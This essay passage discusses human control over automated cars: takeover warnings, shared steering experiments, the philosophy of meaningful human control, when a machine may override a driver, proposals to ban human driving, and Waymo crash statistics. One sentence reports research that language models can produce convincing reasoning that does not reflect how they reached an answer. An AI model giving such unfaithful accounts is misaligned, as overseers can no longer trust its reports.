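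Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation, and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left a buffer of six seconds on average after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. If the car predicted that a driver holding a phone would need four seconds, it might give ten seconds' warning. At 120 km/h, it would have to recognise the problem 333 metres ahead. That is realistic for the end of an approved stretch of motorway, but much harder for debris on the road. If the car misses the hazard, predicting the driver's takeover time doesn't help.

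Of the three remedies, only shared steering could help with a silent failure, because the driver is always steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car.

- **Shared control:** The driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels what the automation is trying to do and continually corrects it.
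- **Traded control:** The automation steers alone until the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, and then it lets go completely. It gradually resumes once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset, a steering wheel that could push back, and no pedals. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, and they had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Each person drove once by hand, then four times with each kind of steering. On every automated drive, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path, so they would collide unless the driver intervened. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from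 1 to 10.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering than with traded steering, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often and with a lower peak force. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured, because the researchers counted the first opposing force on the wheel as the reaction under shared steering, but the transfer of authority under traded steering. The longer margin is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how they defined a reaction.

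Participants also tended to rate shared steering higher for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust, though the researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory. Participants felt about equally responsible under both kinds of steering. Several wrote that they felt in control when they could easily override the steering and always had access to the wheel, and that they lost this feeling when strong forces opposed what they intended to do. One felt less responsible after the shared steering seemed to force certain moves.

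The most surprising result was that the data confirmed only one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between drivers' ratings and their behaviour. When driver and automation pushed against each other more, drivers felt that the car understood them less, although it was only following a recorded path and could not understand anyone. A second link was significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, as drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures tended to feel more in control.

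George and colleagues considered whether feeling in control had made people complacent. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control than the other kind of steering. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. With 24 participants, neither explanation is secure, and the researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measurement.

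The experiment supports shared steering in one respect, but it didn't test the hardest part of supervision, which is staying ready for a rare failure. Participants knew that the automation might fail, and they experienced eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving, whereas a real supervisor might go months without one. The human was also always right in these conflicts, so the study can't show what happens when a driver steers against a car that has correctly detected something in the blind spot.

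Practice might help too. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. Drivers could likewise drive part of each journey themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already taken over from the car even once did so one second faster the next time, though both takeovers were in the same experiment and the improvement may not last. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

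### Authority and ability

A supervising driver normally has authority over the car, in that the system gives way when they brake or turn the wheel. To be able to intervene, the driver must also notice the problem, know what to do and do it in time. A driver can have the legal right to take over and feel in control without being able to do this. In the Delft simulator, the people who felt most in control tended to be slower.

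For many purposes, drivers have both the authority and the ability to control an automated car. A driver who dislikes the route, thinks the car is following a lorry too closely or doesn't want to continue in fog can see the problem in time to act. Drivers' authority is worth keeping even if they would be useless in an emergency. They are most likely to lack the ability when the car fails suddenly at high speed without alerting them, which is also when a mistake does the most damage.

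Holding drivers responsible does not give them the ability to control the car. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described a driver who is held responsible for a crash even though the road is so boring that nobody could pay attention without actually driving. He called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. People may even accept the role willingly. In the Delft experiment, participants had been told they must intervene, and they felt responsible under both kinds of steering.

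Bainbridge's rule for industrial plants would put the responsibility on the designer. If a failure can become dangerous within a few seconds and without warning, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. Under the same rule, drivers of automated cars could still brake and steer, but a manufacturer could not rely on them to catch a failure that leaves too little time to take over.

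## Can a car with no driver be under human control?

Drivers who supervise automated cars often cannot act in time, so removing them may reduce human control less than it seems. Some philosophers even argue that people can control a car with nobody at the wheel if its behaviour responds to human reasons and somebody understands the car well enough to be responsible for what it does. They call this meaningful human control.

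The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but engineers and lawmakers had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and briefly applied it to cars. They pointed out that a person can take part in a process without controlling it, for instance if their whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

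### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from the debate about free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it. People have this control if the mental process that leads to the action meets two requirements.

- It responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
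- It is the person's own. They have taken responsibility for it, which means they see that their choices affect the world and that other people may blame or praise them for the effects.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know they ought to go out, but be unable to, because their decision-making does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well, but through a process that somebody else implanted. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is not excused, because they chose to rely on the coin knowing it was random.

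Neither requirement means that the person could have acted differently. Philosophers sometimes illustrate this with a learner in a dual-control car who turns right because she wants to. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go left, but never has to intervene. The learner could not have gone left, but she still guided the car. This makes it easier to see how people might control a car they cannot override.

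### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from minds to machines. They argue that if people act through an automated system, the system is part of the process that leads to the action. It must therefore respond to human reasons, a condition they call tracking, and somebody must take responsibility for it, a condition they call tracing.

**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because it would show a different reading if the room were colder. An automated car has to track the facts in the same way, detecting a cyclist if there is one and only then, so it fails if it classifies a cyclist as a signpost. It also has to track people's reasons, so that it would behave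 differently if the relevant reasons were different. A car that detects the cyclist but passes ten centimetres away fails to meet this second requirement.

**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea extends how we commonly judge drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to be in control when they crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

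With a complex machine, someone other than the operator may have made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do their duty in an emergency, but they must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. If an engineer or inspector failed to do their part, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

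Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. In one military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap. A similar gap arises with cars if drivers agree to take the blame because they think they can stay alert, while the company's engineers know they cannot.

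Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracking requires a car to follow all traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions that protect road users' interests. The car need not follow an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of those rules. They say people can also meet the tracking condition by changing the road. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane could keep them apart. For cars that still have drivers, tracing may require new training and licences, and research into whether drivers can do what the maker expects of them.

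### Plans above pedals

A car usually has many human reasons to respond to at once. The philosopher Giulio Mecacci, working with Santoni de Sio, arranged these reasons on a scale according to how directly they bear on the car's behaviour. The scale adapts Michon's three layers of driving decisions and adds moral reasons above them (Suryana, 2026, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*).

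| Level | Example of a reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Values and norms | Cyclists should be safe from cars | Lawmakers and the public |
| Plans | To be at work by nine | The driver or passenger |
| Manoeuvres | To overtake while the other lane is clear | The driver, if there is one |
| Controls | To steer left or brake | The driver, if there is one |

Reasons near the bottom are usually simpler and closer in time to what the car does. Nobody in a driverless car has these reasons during the journey, so designers must anticipate them or let the car infer them from the plans and norms higher up.

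Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a sample rule from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio for settling conflicts between reasons. Under this rule, the car acts on the reason closest to its behaviour, unless that reason conflicts with a more distant one. In their thought experiment, Lucy chooses to drive home manually, and the car lets her. It later detects an obstruction that she isn't slowing down for, and takes back control because a crash would defeat the more distant aim of safety.

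On this scale, more automation can sometimes mean more human control. In 2016, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a driver died when a car that was steering itself misclassified a large white lorry as part of the sky. The car was well designed to respond to its controls, and pressing the brake in time would have stopped it, so it tracked the driver's immediate intentions. But it did not track the driver's much more important plan to arrive alive. A more capable system that recognised the lorry, or detected that the driver was not watching and pulled over, would have done what the driver wanted without any action from them.

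This result holds only where the machine is better than a driver at turning a person's plans into action, which has to be shown for each system and each kind of road. It does not show that automated cars generally track plans better than people do, since an attentive driver in an ordinary car already brings plans and values to every movement of the wheel.

### Behind a cyclist

Most conflicts between human reasons on the road are much less dramatic than a fatal crash. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed experts a video of one such conflict. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it maintains its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double line forbids crossing into the opposite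 lane, which is currently empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

Every minute behind the cyclist makes the passenger half a minute late. At least four people have reasons that might count:

- The passenger wants to reach the meeting on time, and unhurt.
- The cyclist wants plenty of room, and may also dislike having a car close behind.
- The lawmaker wants both of them to keep to their own side, because crossing the line is dangerous.
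- A driver following the car wants it not to hold up the traffic.

Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule, the car waits because the passenger's plan conflicts with a more distant legal norm. But the cyclist's safety is also a norm, and the rule does not rank one norm above another. If a long queue forms and frustrated drivers start overtaking recklessly, obeying the line may endanger the cyclist, whom it was partly meant to protect.

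Waiting behind the cyclist is also not enough to show that the car tracks these reasons. A car programmed never to cross a solid line would also wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van, so its waiting has nothing to do with the cyclist. A car that tracked the reasons behind the line would treat the van and the cyclist differently, or at least request a person's permission to pass the van. If it did overtake the cyclist, it would pull back if an oncoming car appeared and leave more room if the cyclist wobbled.

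Suryana and colleagues approached 35 specialists in automated vehicles and interviewed 18 of them. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Their fields included engineering, psychology, ethics and law. Before seeing the video, the experts said what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted their answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including legality, safety, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. The experts then predicted what would happen behind the cyclist and explained why.

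Those who expected the car to wait mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected somebody to end up driving round the cyclist gave a wider range of reasons, including the passenger's hurry. Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one, a specialist in law, said it should stay behind. Several thought it should overtake despite the line, because a car following closely may distress the cyclist, frustrate other people and disrupt traffic. Experts cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason not to hold up a queue.

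Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these answers. An automated car should always put safety first, and it should obey the law by default. It may depart from the law, within careful limits, if strict obedience would defeat other legitimate aims and safety does not suffer. The third guideline conflicts with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that the car obey all traffic rules, so people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about how a car must behave on an ordinary road to meet it.

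The interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how to rank them. The researchers asked the experts for predictions about the video, so only those who chose to offer a view said what the car should do. Five experts imagined a human taking the wheel to get past, which would be impossible in many driverless cars. The researchers also asked specialists what cyclists, passengers and lawmakers would care about instead of interviewing people in those roles. Cyclists, for example, might feel differently about a car crossing a solid line to overtake them because a passenger has a meeting.

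Now suppose the car does overtake and meets a motorcycle coming round a bend. The passenger chose only the destination and probably doesn't know how the car trades off delay against crossing a painted line. Tracing would most likely lead to the engineer who set how readily the car crosses lines, the manager who approved the car for this road and, if the car requested remote assistance, the person who authorised the manoeuvre.

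Suppose nobody gave such permission. The engineer knew that the sensors detect distant motorcycles late, but thought the manager decided where overtaking was acceptable. The manager accepted responsibility for that decision, but thought the sensors were reliable. Tracing fails because neither of them both knew about the risk and accepted responsibility for it. This is so even though both are conscientious and the company may well have to pay compensation. The company could have avoided this by giving one person both the test results and the authority to forbid the manoeuvre.

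Watching the car would not have revealed the problem, because it would drive the same way however the company divided the work. Suryana's dissertation, which includes a version of the interview study, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in a driving simulator. Behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone.

### Which reasons, and whose?

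The tracking condition is ambiguous about what counts as a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers distinguish *normative* reasons, which favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, for which somebody acts. Suppose the passenger behind the cyclist wants to hurry because she believes her meeting starts at nine, but a colleague has moved it to ten. Her belief motivates her to overtake, although no fact about the meeting favours overtaking.

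Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found that people working on the theory usually had something like motivating reasons in mind, since they wrote of intentions and plans. He argues that they should mean normative reasons. The theory is plausible because it draws on accounts of individual responsibility. Under those accounts, drug addicts are excused because they cannot respond to good reasons to stop, even though they do act on motivating reasons, their overwhelming desires.

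Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to use both meanings in their examples. They require a system to respond to relevant moral reasons. But they also say that a weapon meets the tracking condition if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it serves the commander's reasons, however wrong. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

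Veluwenkamp's reading would stop a car from following foolish or malicious instructions, but it may go too far. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski discusses giving the car a moral version of its operational design domain, which would list the moral questions it may consider and exclude the passenger's choice of destination. A better answer may be that people's entitlement to run their own lives is itself a normative reason. This would explain why the car should go to the casino but should not drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, another of Kozlovski's examples.

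A further difficulty concerns whose reasons they are. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is equally a reason for everybody. The cyclist's safety is then a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the lawmaker alike. If the car responds to it, that does not reveal which of them is in control, and so cannot help to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

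1. Reject moral theories on which all reasons are shared in this way.
2. Return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody in particular, and find a new justification for the theory.
3. Leave responsibility entirely to tracing, and use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

He prefers the third, which has the least serious drawbacks. But it weakens the claim that tracking is a form of *control*. A car could respond to every good reason while ignoring what everyone involved wanted. It would behave well, but it is hard to see who would be controlling it. Counting the passenger's and the public's decisions among the good reasons, as the casino example suggests we should, restores some of the connection with human control.

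Even a complete list of good reasons may not settle what the car should do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, illustrates it with the choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal. The same may be true of the passenger's lateness and the cyclist's unease. If they were exactly equal, ten more seconds of delay would be enough to justify overtaking, which seems far too precise. A program that scored both would have to invent a common unit.

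Kozlovski discusses two ways of choosing in such cases, though nobody has yet worked out how to apply them to meaningful human control. People can stipulate a more precise standard, or they can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. For example, a public rule that cars must wait behind cyclists for up to two minutes would do something like both. The rule would be partly arbitrary, but so are many speed limits. It would also help with tracing. The cyclist's unease alone would not explain why it mattered more than the meeting, but with the rule in place, a person asked why the car waited could point to a decision that people had made.

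### Can learned behaviour respond to reasons?

Many automated cars learn part of their behaviour from examples, and a system trained this way can behave correctly while relying on the wrong cues. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A car might likewise learn to leave room for cyclists by recognising cycle lanes, and then pass too close to a cyclist where there was no lane.

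Copying human drivers does not solve this. Suryana argues that a system trained to imitate drivers can reproduce their mistakes, and that software which learns courteous driving from data learns the pattern without the reasons that make it courteous. For example, a driver may stay further behind a cyclist because the road is icy, but a car that has learned only the usual distance would not.

Defenders of the theory can reply that tracking requires the car's behaviour to vary reliably with reasons that people supply. The car does not need to have or understand those reasons itself, just as a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding heat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for systems that work by probability, as long as they are reliable enough for their purpose. Engineers can therefore investigate tracking by changing one thing at a time, such as testing the car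 with the same cyclist without a cycle lane, at night, or on a cargo bike.

This reply seems right, but it makes tracking a matter of degree and evidence. Nobody can test every road and every kind of bicycle, and retraining may alter behaviour that engineers have already checked. Asking the system for its reasons is a poor substitute for testing. Kozlovski cites research showing that language models can write out convincing reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer.

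### Control without an operator

The most basic objection is that the theory preserves human control by redefining it. A critic might say that if nobody can steer or brake, nobody is in control, and that talk of tracking only disguises this. The amended Vienna Convention is open to a similar objection, because it deems the driver requirement satisfied when a car has no driver.

But the theory is much more demanding than the convention. It would rule out the overtaking car whose engineer and manager each misunderstood the other's role, even if it complied with every regulation. It would also rule out a car with a person at the wheel if that person could not realistically do what the maker expects. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control in the moral sense does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time.

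The critic's objection is stronger for situations that nobody foresaw. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person can take in a new reason and act on it at once. The designers of a driverless car have to do most of their thinking before the journey. Suppose a police officer waves traffic across the solid line because of a gas leak further along the road. A human driver would understand, but the car will respond properly only if its makers prepared it for something similar or if it can get help from a person. People therefore need a way to give the car new reasons during the journey, even if they never steer it.

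Suryana describes a later version of tracing that requires at least one person to remain in the car's control loop who understands the system well enough and can intervene when necessary. That would bring back a form of override, though the person might be in a control room. The original condition is weaker, since a designer who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the condition without being able to stop the car.

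Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, so meeting both does not prove that a car is under such control. Suryana treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a car finally reaches, and predicts that nobody will ever declare a system fully under it. Both views leave room to add a requirement that somebody can stop the car.

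The theory therefore supports some parts of the subordination principle better than others. Tracking makes concrete the demand that people set the machine's purposes, and tracing does the same for the demand that a person answer for what it does. A driverless car could meet both conditions, but neither guarantees that people can override the machine or protects them from becoming dependent on it.

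Separate lanes could even make tracking work against that last demand. Keeping cyclists away from automated cars gives the cars fewer relevant reasons to respond to, which makes it easier to respond to all of them. But one expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues warned that lanes reserved for automated vehicles could exclude people who cannot afford one. A city could bring its cars under meaningful human control this way and leave its cyclists with fewer places to ride.

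## When may safety override a person's wish to control the car?

A car can meet both conditions of meaningful human control even if nobody is able to overrule it. But most cars still have a driver, and machines increasingly correct or block what the driver does. Automatic emergency braking restricts the driver for a second or two, a speed limiter does so for a whole journey, and a ban on human driving would be permanent. The longer a restriction lasts, and the more it stops people doing what they want, the better the evidence for it needs to be.

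### The pilot must be in command

The best-known rule on this question comes from aviation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA, Billings (1991) told airliner designers that the human operator must be in command. Billings reasoned that pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for a safe flight, so American regulations give them almost unlimited authority to meet it. To use that authority, pilots must stay involved, know what is happening and be able to predict and monitor the automation. The automation should also monitor the pilots, because people fail too.

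Automation must therefore stay subordinate to the pilot. It may take command only in situations people have defined in advance, and even then the pilot should be able to override it easily. Billings expected that systems which then only warned of high ground, other aircraft or wind shear would one day be able to act on their own, and asked whether they should be allowed to. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground had already fallen sharply after ground-proximity warnings arrived in 1975, although pilots still flew the escape manoeuvre themselves.

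Aircraft makers disagreed about how far to follow the rule. Aviation Today (1999) contrasts Boeing's soft limits with Airbus's hard ones. In a Boeing, a pilot who approaches a limit gets warnings and feels the controls stiffen, but can still pull harder than 2.5 g to avoid a mountain. Captain Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association, who flew the Airbus A320, said that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than overstressing it does. This is a good argument for an override, because the limit protects against one danger and the pilot may have seen a worse one. But a hard limit also helps in an emergency, because the pilot can pull back fully without judging how far is too far.

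Billings's reasons apply only partly to cars. Airline pilots train for emergencies, take regular tests and usually fly with a colleague, whereas a driver may have passed one test decades ago. Billings also accepted that there may be no time to evaluate a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, as is normally the case in a car about to crash. The rule also depends on the operator being responsible, so if the law makes a company answer for how a car drives, as the British Act does, the person in the front seat can't claim command on that ground.

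### When the machine should act first

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, deny that the human should always have final authority. They consider drivers who fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows suddenly, and drivers who start to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. In either case, the computer could warn the driver or act itself.

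For braking, their model works as follows.

1. The computer judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous.
2. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is already braking.
3. If it finds that the driver is not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

The computer can be wrong at either of the first two steps, and in this model those errors are independent. Let *a* be the probability that it detects a real danger, *b* the probability that it detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. A warning prevents the crash with probability *a* × *b* × *r*, and automatic braking with probability *a* × *b*. If *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.6, warnings prevent 56 per cent of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

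Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because *r* cannot be more than 1. But this result partly follows from the assumption that the brakes always work and are always enough. The model also gives both methods the same number of false alarms, although a needless warning is annoying and needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan point out this difference but do not quantify it, so their model does not establish how sure the computer must be before it acts.

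For lane changes, they distinguish two ways of intervening. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can push through. Under hard protection, the driver's steering has no effect for a while. Hard protection prevents more crashes when the computer is right, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong. Mistakes are also more likely than with braking, because the computer has to guess early what the driver intends, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and because drivers disagree about how big a gap is safe.

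In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments made no mistakes, so false alarms cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Real systems, which do make mistakes, would probably annoy drivers more. Inagaki and Sheridan prefer soft protection, under which the machine may take authority and the human may take it back.

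### How sure must the machine be?

Adding costs to the model gives a rough answer. Suppose the car's alarm has just gone off, and let

- *q* be the chance that the danger is real;
- *r* be the chance that the driver reacts in time;
- *m* be the chance that the machine's own action fails to prevent the crash;
- *L* be the loss in a crash; and
- *c* be the cost of a needless intervention.

Waiting for the driver has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the crash happens only if the danger is real and the driver is too slow. Letting the machine act costs (1 − *q*)*c* + *qmL*, which covers needless interventions and failed ones. With *r* = 0.6, *m* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, the costs are:

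| | Danger very likely (*q* = 0.9) | Danger unlikely (*q* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the driver | 36 | 2 |
| Let the machine act | 9.5 | 5.25 |

The machine should act once *q* exceeds *c* / (*c* + (1 − *r* − *m*)*L*), which here is 5/35, or about 0.14. At that threshold the machine would be wrong six times out of seven, but letting it act would still be worthwhile because a crash is twenty times as bad as a needless stop.

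The threshold depends heavily on the driver. If the driver reacts in time 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, the machine should wait until *q* is 0.33. At 90 per cent, the machine has no advantage, because it fails just as often as the driver. An attentive driver therefore has a better claim to be left alone than one who is looking at a phone, and a car with a camera on the driver's face could reasonably intervene sooner when their eyes are off the road. Designers can also lower the threshold by making intervention gentler. If a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm instead of 5, the threshold for the 60 per cent driver falls to about 0.03.

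Timing is another reason to let the machine act. A warning must come early enough for the driver to take over, which takes nearly three seconds on average in experiments. Automatic braking can start almost at the last moment, when the computer has more data and *q* is nearer to 0 or 1.

A person's wish to control the car can count as part of *c*, since being overruled may harm them even if nobody gets injured. This harm is tiny when the car brakes for a moment, but it would be considerable if the car chose every manoeuvre for the rest of the driver's life. However, the driver can't decide alone how much weight it gets, because a crash may injure somebody else.

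### Who has the last word in today's rules

Legislators have mostly let the driver win when the machine intervenes, except when a court has already found against that driver.

| Measure | What the machine does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes when a collision is imminent | Usually the driver, who can cancel the braking |
| EU speed assistance | Warns a speeding driver or resists the accelerator | The driver, who can press harder or switch it off |
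| Speed limiters for repeat offenders | Stop the car exceeding a set speed | The court that ordered the limiter |
| US impaired-driving prevention (no rule in force) | Would prevent or limit driving | Probably the machine, unless regulators add an override |

The UN regulation on emergency braking requires that the driver be able to interrupt it, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. This power means little in practice, because the braking may be over before the driver decides to cancel it. Few people seem to mind, as Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture would predict, since almost all drivers want to avoid a crash.

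In the United States, the obstacle has been political and legal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to fit automatic braking that also responds to pedestrians. The agency projected that the rule would save 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to CBT News' *NHTSA finalizes life-saving automatic emergency braking rule*. But in April, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect.

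Speed assistance has been compulsory in all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Often it only warns the driver, and where it does more, it is soft protection in Inagaki and Sheridan's sense. The driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator and can turn the system off, although it comes back on when the car next starts. Leaving the driver in charge makes sense while cars misread signs, for example by applying the limit for a slip road to the motorway. But it means the system does least to slow drivers who are determined to speed.

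A compulsory speed limiter deals with those drivers. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that lets courts order limiters for some people convicted of extreme speeding. This is hard protection, but it is easier to justify than a limiter in every car because the driver's record is evidence of danger and a judge has considered it. If the driver would otherwise lose their licence, the limiter also leaves them with more freedom.

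The American plan for impaired drivers is harder to assess. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline, and opponents call the device a "kill switch". Germany's ethics commission objected to a car that refuses to start for a tired driver. The case for refusing a drunk driver is stronger because legislators have already banned drunk driving, and the car would be enforcing their decision.

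The main difficulty is that most drivers are sober, so even a low false alarm rate can stop more sober drivers than impaired ones. Suppose that one trip in 200 involves an impaired driver, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of sober drivers. In 200,000 trips it would stop 950 impaired drivers and 1,990 sober ones, so *q* is 0.32. That might still justify a warning or a lower maximum speed. Refusing to start the car would be much harder to justify, because it would strand about two sober people, one of whom may be on the way to hospital, for every impaired driver kept off the road. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, *q* would rise to 0.83 and the case for refusing to start would be much stronger.

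### Should human driving become illegal?

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go much further. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), they argue that if driverless cars save lives, as their makers say, people should eventually lose the right to drive.

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it.
2. The public resents danger from driving that is not needed for getting around, which is why laws against drink-driving have such strong support.
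3. Once a car can drive itself with less risk to other people, anyone who takes the wheel adds danger that the journey does not need.
4. Taking the wheel is then wrong, and the law should forbid it.

At that point, they write, human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". By the same argument, it would be unethical for manufacturers to sell driverless cars that were more dangerous than human drivers.

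The comparison with drunkenness may be fair even to a careful driver who is no worse than before, because what counts as negligent often changes when something safer becomes available. Surgeons would now lose their licence for operating with unwashed hands, which was once normal. The second premise is weaker, as Sparrow and Howard partly concede. They point out that the law allows a good deal of avoidable danger, for example by not enforcing lower speed limits. The public evidently tolerates some unnecessary risk for convenience, so a small improvement in safety would not justify a ban.

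They expect the courts to act before parliaments do. Someone injured by a human driver might sue that driver for negligently taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself, or sue the manufacturer for offering manual controls at all. Insurers and hire companies would charge more for cars that people could drive.

One objection to a ban is that governments have not made speed limiters compulsory for everyone, though limiters would also save many lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a limiter as taking something away, whereas driverless technology frees them from a chore. This explains well why people might buy a driverless car, but it does not defend a ban against the objection. A ban takes away something drivers could do before, and is the kind of intervention Inagaki's drivers disliked.

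It is harder to decide which human drivers the machine must be safer than. A small share of drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose 100 people drive equally far, and 10 of them each have 10 crashes per million miles while the other 90 each have 1. The average is 1.9. A machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average but more dangerous than 90 of the drivers. Replacing everyone with the machine would reduce crashes by 21 per cent, but replacing only the 10 dangerous drivers would reduce them by 45 per cent.

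Sparrow and Howard answer that machines will soon become safer than even the best drivers, and that governments should in any case aim to save the most lives. But that aim supports restricting the worst drivers first. A general ban saves more lives than a selective one only when machines are also safer than careful drivers.

### How safe are driverless fleets?

The latest large comparison covers all 271.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash that involved one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

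| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

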